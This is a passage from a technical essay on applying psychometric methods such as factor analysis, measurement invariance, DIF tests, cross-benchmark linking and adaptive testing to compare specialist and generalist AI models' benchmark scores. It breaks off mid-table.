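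Reasoning depended mostly on model size and only slightly on the amount of data, while knowledge depended strongly on both. Instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following but had mixed effects on the other two. These three skills depend on the number of dimensions used in the analysis. With two, instruction following merges with other skills, and with four, the instruction-following interpretation no longer holds. The names are also uncertain. Hardy and colleagues point out that the "knowledge" skill matters about eight times as much for WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, as for MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge.

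None of the 12 benchmarks tests programming, so the method could not find a separate programming skill. Maia Polo and colleagues still predicted the HumanEval scores of Llama 3 70B fairly accurately from its estimated skills, of which reasoning was by far the most important. This approach works for a generalist, whose programming and reasoning tend to improve together. It would probably be inaccurate for Code Llama, which is much better than Llama 2 at programming but worse on MMLU, one of the benchmarks that load on reasoning.

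### Why these specialists stay close to the generalists

Models specialised in code or mathematics share pretraining and a text interface with generalist models, unlike a system such as AlphaGo. About four-fifths of the tokens used to train Code Llama 7B were the two trillion already used to train Llama 2, and further training on code weakened the resulting abilities without erasing them. The text interface allows a code model to process a history question and choose an answer, even if its developers never intended that use. Code also contains comments and documentation in ordinary language, which may explain why StarCoderBase scores above chance on HellaSwag.

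These shared features make it possible to compute a specialist's scores, and often easy to predict them, but the same score may not mean the same thing for a specialist as for a generalist.

An extra component for code or mathematics may also reflect the priorities of the companies in the sample. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, coding and mathematics are on the same side of the second component. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that they are on opposite sides of Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component. Different benchmarks may partly explain this, since school arithmetic is far from research mathematics. But if the components reflected only skills, there would be less reason to expect this difference between the two analyses.

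A company's priorities can produce such a component even if the skills are unrelated. Suppose one company prioritises coding and computer use, while another prioritises mathematics and image recognition. Across their models, coding will correlate with computer use, and mathematics with image recognition. Factor analysis will then find a dimension that separates the two pairs, whether or not improving one skill in a pair also improves the other.

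Analysts could distinguish these explanations by subtracting each laboratory's average from its models' scores and repeating the analysis. If the component disappears, it mainly separates laboratories. If it remains, models that are stronger in coding than others from the same laboratory also tend to be stronger in computer use, which is better evidence of a shared skill. Analysts could also include only one model per laboratory and see whether the component appears in a large enough sample.

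## Does the factor measure the same thing in specialists and generalists?

A specialist and a generalist with identical benchmark scores also have identical factor scores. Interpreting those factor scores as equal ability assumes that the benchmarks work the same way for both systems, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. This condition can fail without any sign of it in a single model's results.

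### Four steps of invariance

In 1993 the psychologist William Meredith defined a test as invariant if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the definition as

F(*X* | ξ, *g*) = F(*X* | ξ)

Here *X* is the score, ξ is the ability and *g* is the group. Once the ability is known, the group gives no further information about the score.

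Factor analysts check this by letting the one-factor equation differ between groups. For one benchmark and group *g*, it is

*X* = α_g + λ_g ξ + ε, where ε has variance ψ_g

The intercept α_g is the expected score at an ability of zero, and the loading λ_g is the number of points that one unit of ability adds. The analyst first fits the equation with separate values for each group, then forces more and more of those values to be equal across groups and checks whether the fit gets clearly worse. Each step in the table includes the ones above it. G stands for generalists and S for specialists.

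| Step | Condition for every benchmark | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern of factors (configural) | λ_G and λ_S are zero or non-zero together | Which benchmarks belong to which factor |
| Equal loadings (metric) | λ_G = λ_S | Differences in ability within one group against differences within the other |
| Equal intercepts (scalar, or strong) | α_G = α_S | The level of ability in one group against the level in the other |
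| Equal residual variances (strict) | ψ_G = ψ_S | Raw scores, including their spread |

Generalists and mathematics specialists can have the same pattern of factors but different loadings. Suppose one unit of ability adds 8 points to a generalist's score on a mathematics benchmark but only 2 to a specialist's, because most of the specialists are close to full marks. A gap of 4 points then means a difference of half a unit of ability between two generalists but two units between two specialists.

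If the loadings are equal, the difference between the groups' average scores has two parts:

mean_S − mean_G = (α_S − α_G) + λ(κ_S − κ_G)

where κ is a group's average ability. Only when the intercepts are equal does the whole difference reflect ability.

The last step matters for cut-offs. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points and a residual variance of 30% of the total, a model of average ability has a 3% chance of scoring more than 10 points above the mean. If the residual variance were twice as large for specialists, a specialist of the same ability would have a 10% chance, and would pass a cut-off at that score about three times as often.

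### Ten points from a familiar format

Consider again a battery of five benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, each with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points among generalists. One unit of general ability adds about 8.4 points. A generalist and a specialist both have an ability of exactly zero, but the specialist's developer trained it on many questions in the format of one benchmark. It has learned to eliminate wrong options and to give its answer in the required form, which raises its intercept by ten points:

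- generalist: 50 + 8.4 × 0 = 50
- specialist: 60 + 8.4 × 0 = 60

The usual scoring rule uses the same intercepts for all systems, so it converts the specialist's 60% to a standardised score of +1. With a weight of 0.22 per benchmark, the specialist's factor score is 0.22 instead of zero. If all five benchmarks share the format, its factor score is 1.10, which is higher than that of about 87% of generalists, although its general ability is average.

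Adding more benchmarks in that format slightly increases the error. The estimate becomes more precise, but it approaches 1.2 instead of zero. The statistics for unusual profiles don't reveal the error either. If all five scores are raised, the profile is even and the weighted distance *D*² is zero. If only some are raised, *D*² is at most 4, ignoring noise, which is below the cut-off of 9.5.

Even a large sample of specialists would not by itself show whether the factor measures the same thing in both groups. If every specialist scores ten points higher on all five benchmarks, an intercept of 60 with an ability of zero and an intercept of 50 with an ability of 1.2 fit the data equally well. To choose between them, the analyst has to assume that at least one benchmark, called an anchor, has the same intercept in both groups, but specialised training can distort anchors too. *Differential Item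 Functioning* (2026), a review of methods, warns that when the anchors are uncertain, test questions that work differently across groups can be mistaken for differences in ability, and the analyst needs some other source of information.

Researchers can estimate such answering habits in real models. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BBH. They estimated how much each model's score was affected by a tendency to do better or worse on questions with a particular correct answer, as a model that favours "yes" would. They also found that models with similar accuracy can succeed on different questions.

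### Differential item functioning

The same problem can arise in individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. A difference in the groups' overall success rates on the question is neither necessary nor sufficient for DIF.

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts test takers into bands by total score and compares the groups only within each band. In this invented example, 150 generalists and 150 specialists answer one question.

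| | Generalists right | Generalists wrong | Specialists right | Specialists wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low band | 10 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| High band | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

Both groups have a success rate of 60%. Within the bands, however, the specialists do better, with 50% against 33% in the low band and 80% against 67% in the high one. The test combines the bands into one odds ratio:

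α_MH = Σ(*A*ₖ*D*ₖ/*N*ₖ) / Σ(*B*ₖ*C*ₖ/*N*ₖ)

For each band *k*, *A* to *D* are the four counts in the order of the table, and *N* is their sum. Here the result is 8.55/17.10, or 0.5, so an equally able generalist has half the specialist's odds of a correct answer.

Test developers usually multiply the logarithm of the ratio by −2.35 to get a scale on which zero means no DIF. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) lists the standard classes. Values below 1 in size, or not significantly different from zero, are negligible (A). Values of at least 1.5 in size that are significantly above 1 are large (C), and the rest are intermediate (B). The boundary between A and B corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53, according to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026). In the example, the odds differ by a factor of two, which gives a value of 1.63.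 With 300 models the standard error is about 0.7, so this value is not significantly above 1 and the question is in class B.

*Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that the test implicitly assumes all the other questions are free of DIF, because their total determines the bands. If training on a format helps a specialist equally on every question, the specialist's total rises too. The test then compares it with more able generalists and detects little or no DIF.

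The choice of matching score can also create DIF. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that models pass by refusing harmful requests. When they matched the models on a single refusal score, 13 requests showed DIF. When they matched them separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one did. No requests showed DIF between closed and openly available models, even though the two groups had average scores of 0.78 and 0.51.

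Coding specialists would probably give a similar result. Most programming questions would show DIF if the specialists were matched with generalists on overall score, but there might be none if they were matched on programming score. This would suggest that the questions measure programming equally well in both groups, and that it was wrong to assume one general ability explains all the answers. But matching on programming score is also less able to detect a real problem, because that score comes from the same questions being tested. Stewart and colleagues make the same reservation about their own result.

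### An audit of MMLU

The largest study of this kind for language models is *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, September 2026), which used the answers of 1,000 openly available models to all 14,042 questions in MMLU. It kept the benchmark designers' division into science subjects (3,153 questions, including mathematics and engineering) and other subjects (10,889 questions), and estimated two abilities for each model.

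The two abilities correlated at 0.965, so they share about 93% of their variance. A second method, which compared equally long sets of questions and corrected for measurement error, gave 0.977. The correlation is still reliably below 1. When Paquin and Jain hid 5% of the answers, the version with two abilities predicted them better than the version with one, by more than eight times the standard error of the difference. But the gain was tiny. Spread over the 703,696 hidden answers, it amounts to raising the probability assigned to each actual answer by about 0.03% of its value.

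One number is therefore enough to describe most models. After standardising both abilities, Paquin and Jain found that 83.5% of the models had a gap of less than 0.25 standard deviations between them. Most of the exceptions had higher science ability than the other ability, and the audit describes them as models tuned for reasoning. Its example is Qwen2-72B, with a gap of 0.88, more than four times the typical gap of 0.19. Alibaba released Qwen2-72B as a general-purpose model, so a model can depart from the common pattern without being a specialist in the ordinary sense. A correlation of 0.965 across 1,000 models is compatible with a few such cases.

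The practical effect is less certain. Of the 50 best models by total score, 22% were not among the 50 best in science. But random groups of 19 subjects gave almost the same figure (22.4%), so the mismatch may have little to do with science.

Paquin and Jain's audit mainly examined what makes questions difficult. They measured nine features of each question's text, such as the length of its chain of reasoning, the rarity of its words and the density of names, and tested whether these predicted difficulty in the same way in both parts of MMLU. The effects differed between the two parts. A higher density of names made science questions harder but had almost no effect elsewhere. This was the only difference of the nine that remained significant under the strictest statistical correction, and the joint test of all nine narrowly missed significance under that correction (p = 0.06). Together, the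 features explained under 4% of the variation in difficulty.

Invariance fails here across groups of questions given to the same models, whereas comparing a specialist with a generalist requires invariance across groups of models given the same questions. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that unequal questions do not prove that a single ability scale is invalid for comparing models.

The paper's Appendix D separately tests for differential item functioning (DIF) across model families. It uses the Mantel-Haenszel method with ten bands of ability, and the reference group is 319 models from Meta's Llama family. DIF was intermediate or large for 43% of the questions in the comparison with Mixtral models, 45% with Solar and 30% with Yi. For all three families, the rate was about seven percentage points higher in science than in other subjects. This gap remained in a second pass based on the 4,714 questions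 with negligible DIF in all three comparisons.

These rates are high, but near-duplicate models may explain much of them, because the 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of base family and size. If a family consisted entirely of slight variants of one base model, nearly all of them would give the same result as the base model on any question, whether right or wrong. Among Llama models of the same overall ability, perhaps 70% would answer that question correctly. Almost every question would then show strong DIF, even if all of them measured the same ability in both families.

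Matching models on overall ability also means that questions favouring another family over Llama must be roughly balanced by questions favouring Llama. The test can therefore show that two families have different strengths, but not that MMLU's total score is unfair to either. None of the groups it compares is defined by specialisation.

### Training for the test

Sühr and colleagues argue that the assumption of invariance already breaks down when developers tune models to different degrees on different data. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a gain of ten points in law would add about 1.3 points to the total, while the same gain in chemistry would add only 0.2. Tuning a model on legal questions could raise its total considerably, and Sühr and colleagues call it absurd to describe that as an increase in general intelligence.

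The number of questions affects the size of the distortion but does not cause it. Legal training has raised the intercepts of the law questions in the factor equation for one model and not for others, so invariance would fail even if law and chemistry had equal weight. The argument is a sound reason not to assume invariance, but Sühr and colleagues do not measure how far it fails between differently tuned models. They also accept that benchmarks can rank models well even when they measure a trait poorly.

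A related problem is training on the test task, which means preparing a model for the kind of question in a benchmark without using the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argued in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024) that differences in such preparation distort comparisons between models. Fine-tuning every model on the same task material before testing could correct this. In the earlier example, it would raise the generalist from 50% to 60% and leave the already prepared specialist at 60%, removing the false difference.

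Equal preparation works best when the test's format is easy to separate from the ability being tested. For example, a model learns little history by practicing how to eliminate multiple-choice options. But practice on competition mathematics improves the tested ability itself, so equal preparation could also remove a real difference between a specialist and a generalist. It requires access to the models' weights, and the evaluator ends up testing a slightly different system from the one people use.

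Results from the Open LLM Leaderboard suggest that preparation can help on one benchmark and hurt on others. Hardy and colleagues found that a label for models that use a chat format, which usually goes with instruction tuning, was associated with an increase of 1.82 on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following. It was also associated with decreases of 1.03 and 0.66 on the factors specific to MuSR and GPQA, and of 0.22 on the general factor. The increase for IFEval was far more stable across sets of questions than the decreases for MuSR and GPQA. A one-factor analysis would combine these changes into a single estimate of general ability.

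### The same questions in other languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, kept the models the same and changed the language of the test. They gave 102 models 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 MMLU questions in seven. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination separately for each language.

Difficulty was fairly stable across languages. On a measure where 1 means that the questions have the same order in every language, agreement on difficulty was 0.54 for arithmetic and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the subject areas of MMLU. Agreement on discrimination was only 0.19 for arithmetic and 0.13 to 0.32 for MMLU, and noise was not the main reason it was so low. When the researchers split the models into random halves, the two halves' estimates of discrimination in the same language correlated at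 0.61 on average, whereas estimates from different languages correlated at about 0.10.

Discrimination corresponds to the loading and difficulty to the intercept, so discrimination, the less stable of the two here, has to be equal at the earlier step. This instability affects factor scores, because they give more weight to questions with high discrimination. Dhar and colleagues used the results in one language to pick the most informative half of the MMLU questions, then ranked new models on those questions in another language. The ranking correlated at 0.88 with the full test when they picked questions by difficulty alone, but at 0.78 when they also used discrimination.

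Question difficulty was not fully stable across languages either. With the most stable quarter of the questions as anchors, 48% of the other arithmetic problems and 32% of the other MMLU questions showed significant differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. For MMLU, the rate ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili.

The groups in this study are languages, so its percentages don't apply to specialists. But its results suggest first checking how well single questions separate strong models from weak ones. Translation changes this even though it leaves the task almost unchanged, and specialised training could easily change it more.

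### How many specialists a test would need

The direct test would be a multi-group factor analysis, which applies the four steps to specialists and generalists together. No published study appears to have done this for language models grouped by specialisation, architecture or training in reasoning. The analysis by Hardy and colleagues comes closest because it relates factor scores to kinds of tuning, including tuning for a domain. But it uses the same loadings and difficulties for all models, so it assumes invariance rather than testing it.

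One reason may be a shortage of specialists, though the number needed depends on the step. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.7 among generalists and at 0.5 among specialists, either because the loadings differ or because the specialists span a narrower range of ability. An analyst would need about 160 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. With thousands of generalists, about 80 specialists would be enough.

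Unequal intercepts are easier to find, provided the loadings are equal and the anchors are sound. In the five-benchmark battery, three specialists would usually be enough to detect a ten-point shift on one benchmark relative to the other four. Detecting a three-point shift would take about 33 specialists.

All these numbers refer to independent models. The 14 code models analysed by Ruan and colleagues came from only four families, and thousands of fine-tunes of a few base models would not be a much better sample. Kearns doubts that the standard statistics for factor models apply to language models as they do to people. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models per developer, which they call a pragmatic rule. They warn that similarities among one developer's models may have inflated the differential item functioning they found.

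The test cannot be run on a single specialist. For each group, the five-benchmark model has 15 unknowns: five loadings, five intercepts and five residual variances. A large group provides 20 statistics for estimating them (five averages, five variances and ten covariances), but one specialist provides only five scores. Those scores also cannot define its loadings, because a loading describes how scores change from less able to more able members of a group.

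Testing the same system repeatedly does not create such a group, because the results show only how one system's answers vary from run to run. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-question personality test 100 times and compared the loadings with those of 470 people. A question about inventiveness had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. They had to drop 18 questions because the answers never varied.

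An evaluator can still run experiments on a single specialist, an advantage over psychology that Sühr and colleagues emphasise. If the specialist may have benefited from a familiar format, the evaluator can give it the same 400 questions once as multiple choice and once as open questions, and do the same with some generalists. The difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of at most about 3.5 points. If the specialist drops from 60% to 50% while similar generalists stay near 50% on both versions, its ten-point lead probably came from the format. Further experiments could vary the wording, the order of the options or the required form of the answer. Each experiment tests only one suspected cause of an unequal intercept, so the evaluator must already have that cause in mind.

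## Can models tested on different benchmarks be placed on one scale?

A specialist mathematics model may have results on five mathematics benchmarks, and a generalist model on ten different ones. Comparing them requires linking, which uses shared tests or shared test takers to place results from different tests on one scale. A shared test must measure the same ability in both models. Even when it does, the specialist's position on the scale can depend heavily on which tests are shared.

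### Linking in education

Examination boards face the same problem whenever they replace last year's questions, and they have three standard designs for solving it.

In a common-item design, two groups of pupils take different tests that share some questions. Each group's results have their own analysis, which sets zero at that group's average ability. Suppose three shared questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the first group's analysis and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in the second's. Since the questions are the same, the second group must be half a unit more able on average, and adding 0.5 to all the values from its analysis puts them on the first group's scale. This design assumes that the shared questions are equally hard for equally able pupils in either group and that they represent the whole test. If they are all on algebra and the second group has had extra algebra lessons, the analyst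 will overestimate that group's ability in everything else.

Scores on two tests can be linked through common test takers, people who take both. The conversion tables between the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, are based on the scores of students who took both. This method assumes that taking one test doesn't affect the result on the other and that people who take both resemble those who take only one.

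In the equivalent-groups design, the tests have no questions in common and nobody takes more than one of them. The exam board assigns the tests at random, so in large groups any difference in average scores comes from the tests. Without random assignment, the difference could just as well come from the people in each group.

| Design | Counterpart for AI | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Common items | A benchmark that specialists and generalists both take | Specialised training may change what the benchmark measures |
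| Common test takers | Models with scores on both sets of benchmarks | Few models have all the scores, and hardly any of those are specialists |
| Equivalent groups | Random assignment of models to benchmarks | Developers and testers choose the benchmarks, and one specialist is not a group |

*Just One g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) studied 436 adults who took three separate batteries of mental tests, with 42 tests in all. Because the same people took every battery, the researchers could extract a general factor from each and estimate the correlations between the factors. These were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, so the choice of battery hardly mattered. In a follow-up with five batteries (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008), the lowest correlation was 0.77, and it involved a battery of only four similar pattern puzzles. A narrow battery may therefore give a somewhat different factor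 even when the test takers are the same.

Computing the correlation between two AI benchmarks requires enough models that have taken both. Epoch AI found 17 benchmarks in its collection where every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These figures support placing widely tested models on a common scale, but few of those models are specialists.

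### A shared scale for 179 models

The most developed attempt to link AI benchmarks is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They use the formula of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the slope α corresponds to a question's discrimination, and σ is the S-shaped curve that converts a logit to a score.

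The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. The researchers excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Loosening this rule gave more models implausibly high or low capability estimates. They also avoided systems that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many agent programs built for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, because they thought the estimates for such systems might be unrepresentative. The scale therefore covers generalist models partly because the researchers selected for them.

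Different sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes can fit the same scores equally well. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions, because the differences *C* − *D* stay the same. Neither does halving all capabilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then found the values that minimised the squared errors plus a small penalty on large values. On this scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40, GPT-4 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-5 would score 93% on WinoGrande, even if it has not been tested on it.

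In cross-validation, where the formula predicts scores left out of the fit, the typical error was about ten percentage points. The fit was better for benchmarks with more data, with an average *R*² of 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on multimodal tasks. If general-purpose models from two companies differ from their predicted scores in opposite directions, a specialized model may differ from its predicted scores by much more.

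Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the common scale, even though no answers would change. The estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because almost every model scores near zero on them, and scores at the flat end of the curve provide little information about difficulty.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

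Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index uses the same formula but now estimates it with a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

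The inclusion rule could exclude an extreme specialist. A system that scores 97% on every mathematics benchmark and 3% on everything else may have dozens of scores but none in the required range.

Epoch AI calculates that the highest values on the index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put the same model at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174. New results and refitting can both change a model's value, and Epoch AI warns of slight shifts even for models whose own data have not changed. The values are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the top two models on the index both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its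 own employees.

Separate indices cover mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that domain alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). It then rescales these estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 again score 130 and 150. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

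Cybersecurity required more work because the general index contains almost no benchmarks for it. The analysts added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fitted all the benchmarks together. Some systems, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity value but no general one, and Epoch AI does not try to derive a general value from the cybersecurity value.

### Two sets with nothing in common

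Suppose a group of generalists has taken only knowledge benchmarks and a group of mathematics specialists has taken only mathematics benchmarks. The analyst can add any constant to all the capabilities and difficulties in the specialist set, since

(*C* + δ) − (*D* + δ) = *C* − *D*

Every predicted score is the same for any value of δ, so the data cannot determine δ. The table shows one system from each group, with all slopes equal to 1.

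| | Capability | Difficulty of its benchmark | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Specialist, original values | 0 | −1 | 73% |
| Specialist, with 3 added | 3 | 2 | 73% |

Adding 3 to the original values moves the specialist ahead of the generalist in capability. More data of the same kind would not settle which is more capable, because the values for a thousand more specialists and a hundred more mathematics benchmarks would all shift by the same amount.

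Software may hide this problem. A penalty on large values, like the one in the original Rosetta Stone fit, pulls both sets towards zero, so the program still reports a capability for every model. The comparison between the sets then comes entirely from the penalty. A Bayesian fit with wide, flat priors is safer because the arbitrary shift should appear as a very wide range of plausible values.

If two sets of results already use the same unit, one shared model is enough to fix the shift between their scales. If they don't, the analyst needs either two shared models of different capability or one shared benchmark whose slope and difficulty can be estimated in both sets. These minimums allow a comparison but leave no extra data for checking it.

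The connection can also run through a chain of models and benchmarks, but errors build up with each link. If four links have independent errors of 0.3 units each, the whole chain has an error of 0.6 units. Anthropic had this problem when it built its own version of the index for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connected the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic advised against comparing its values directly with Epoch AI's.

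### One anchor

A single anchor removes the arbitrary shift, but it can put a specialist almost anywhere. Take an anchor with slope 1 and difficulty 0, so that a model's position is the logit of its score. A mathematics specialist scores 88% on a mathematics test and 27% on a test of general knowledge:

- with the mathematics test as anchor, *C* = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ +2
- with the knowledge test as anchor, *C* = ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1

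The specialist is well above the average generalist, at 0, on one version of the scale and well below it on the other. Both calculations are correct, and each fits its one score perfectly, so the analyst sees no misfit that would indicate a problem.

Using both anchors makes the problem visible but does not solve it. The least-squares position is +0.3, which predicts about 58% on each test and misses both scores by about 30 percentage points. If the analyst instead uses nine mathematics tests like the first and one knowledge test, the position rises to +1.5. A specialist's estimated "general" capability therefore depends on how many benchmarks from its speciality the analyst includes.

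Generalists show a milder version of this. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics index and 164 on the software index. That six-point gap corresponds to about five months of progress at the frontier. Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind GPT-6 Astra on the general index but three points ahead on the software index, at 167.

Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may receive a low index value despite being very capable in its domain. This is likely when testers also run it on benchmarks outside that domain. If all its scores come from that domain, its index value may be far too high.

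*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* changed the anchor benchmark and found that the capability estimates barely moved. The anchor only set the zero and the unit of the scale, and 1,324 scores still connected the models to one another. The result is therefore less reassuring for specialists than it seems, because a specialist that shares only one test with the generalists has no other connection to them.

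All models also need to be tested on the anchor under the same conditions. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software and 99.9% with software adapted to the provider. On an anchor with slope 1 and difficulty 0, these scores would put the same model at 0.5 and 6.9 on the scale. Most of this gap arises because the second score is close to 100%, where small differences in accuracy become large differences in position.

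### Missing scores are not random

It matters why four-fifths of the cells are empty, because developers have an incentive to publish the results that make a model look good. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. But according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that OpenAI created. An analyst has no reason to assume that the missing result would have been typical, though its absence doesn't show that it was poor.

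Independent testers leave gaps too. Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models, so it has fewer results for smaller ones. Testers may also skip benchmarks that are obviously too easy or too hard for a model. The developer of a chemistry model may never test it on legal questions.

Publishing only a model's best results exaggerates its overall level, most of all if the model is uneven. A developer might test a model on ten benchmarks and publish the best four. If the model's results are normally distributed around its overall level, the best four will be 0.89 standard deviations above that level on average. That exaggerates the level by about 0.45 units for a fairly even generalist with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and by about 1.3 units for a specialist with a standard deviation of 1.5 units.

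The Rosetta Stone paper looked for signs of such effects by comparing capabilities estimated from nine recent benchmarks that a leading developer had reported at least once with those from ten that none had reported. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. The difference was not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor. But because the comparison averages over many models, it could easily miss a developer leaving out a few bad results for one of them. Epoch AI guards against this mainly by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad.

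Some analysts fill the gaps by imputation, estimating each missing score from the available ones. Epoch AI did this in its study of "Claudiness". Analysts usually assume that scores are "missing at random", meaning that, given the known scores, the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. A developer that hides bad results violates this assumption.

Imputation also assumes that the new model follows the same correlations as the others. Suppose mathematics and knowledge correlate at 0.7 among generalists, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each. The specialist at +2 in mathematics is then placed at +1.4 in knowledge, or 80% on the knowledge anchor. Its real score is 27%. A fit that skips the empty cells, as the index does, does not fill in scores, but its single capability value still implies the same kind of prediction about untested domains.

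### More than one dimension

A multidimensional formula can describe the specialist without forcing its two scores into one number:

score = σ(α₁*C*₁ + α₂*C*₂ − *d*)

If *C*₁ is mathematical capability and *C*₂ is knowledge, the specialist's position is (2, −1). For a benchmark with a slope of 0.5 on each and *d* = 0, the result is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted score of 62%.

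Linking separate sets of results requires more shared benchmarks when the scale has more dimensions. In one dimension, the analyst has to determine two constants, a shift and a change of unit. In *K* dimensions, the analyst can shift each dimension and mix the dimensions with one another, which leaves *K* + *K*² constants to determine, or 6 for two dimensions and 12 for three. Each shared benchmark provides *K* slopes and one difficulty, so linking two sets requires at least *K* shared benchmarks with different mixtures of skills. In two dimensions, for example, two mathematics tests that depend on the same skills can't replace a mathematics test and a knowledge test.

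If the specialist has only mathematics scores, those scores contain almost no information about *C*₂. The program may still report an estimate based on the correlation between the dimensions among generalists, which is another form of imputation. A regulator who wants a single ranking must also decide how much each dimension counts.

### Adaptive testing

Adaptive tests give each test taker different questions and still report results on one scale. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to language models. They first estimated the difficulty *b* and discrimination *a* of each question from the answers of 102 models. After every answer, their program updates its estimate of the new model's ability and picks the unused question with the most information:

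information = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

For a question with a discrimination of 2, the information is 1 when the difficulty matches the model's ability (an estimated 50% chance of a correct answer) and 0.07 when the question is two units too hard (a 2% chance). The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes 25 well-matched questions, or about 350 that are two units too hard.

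Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models at various stages of training. On MMLU, it predicted ranks on a related benchmark better than random selection did, using one-fiftieth as many questions. With ten questions per benchmark, its predicted ranks were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an existing method of choosing questions.

Two models can thus be compared even if they answer entirely different questions, because the answers of earlier test takers link those questions. But Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each of their six benchmarks. They also tried a single scale for all six and a multidimensional version, and both gave worse results. Adaptive testing therefore reduces the testing needed to link models within a benchmark, but linking across domains still requires anchors.

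A single adaptive test across all domains could miss a specialist model's strengths. If a mathematics specialist fails the first few history questions, the test will move on to easier questions and may never include hard mathematics. An evaluator should run a separate adaptive test in each domain.

### A minimum design for one specialist

For a specialist that can attempt all the shared tests, the number of domains the tests cover matters more than the number of tests. Suppose a system's result on a test is the sum of its overall level, a deviation for the domain and a deviation for the test. The test deviations have a standard deviation of 0.55, as in the earlier battery of benchmarks that correlate at 0.7. The domain deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3 for a generalist and 1.5 for a specialist. If the domains are a random selection of those that matter, the standard errors of the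 overall level are as follows.

| Shared tests | Generalist | Specialist |
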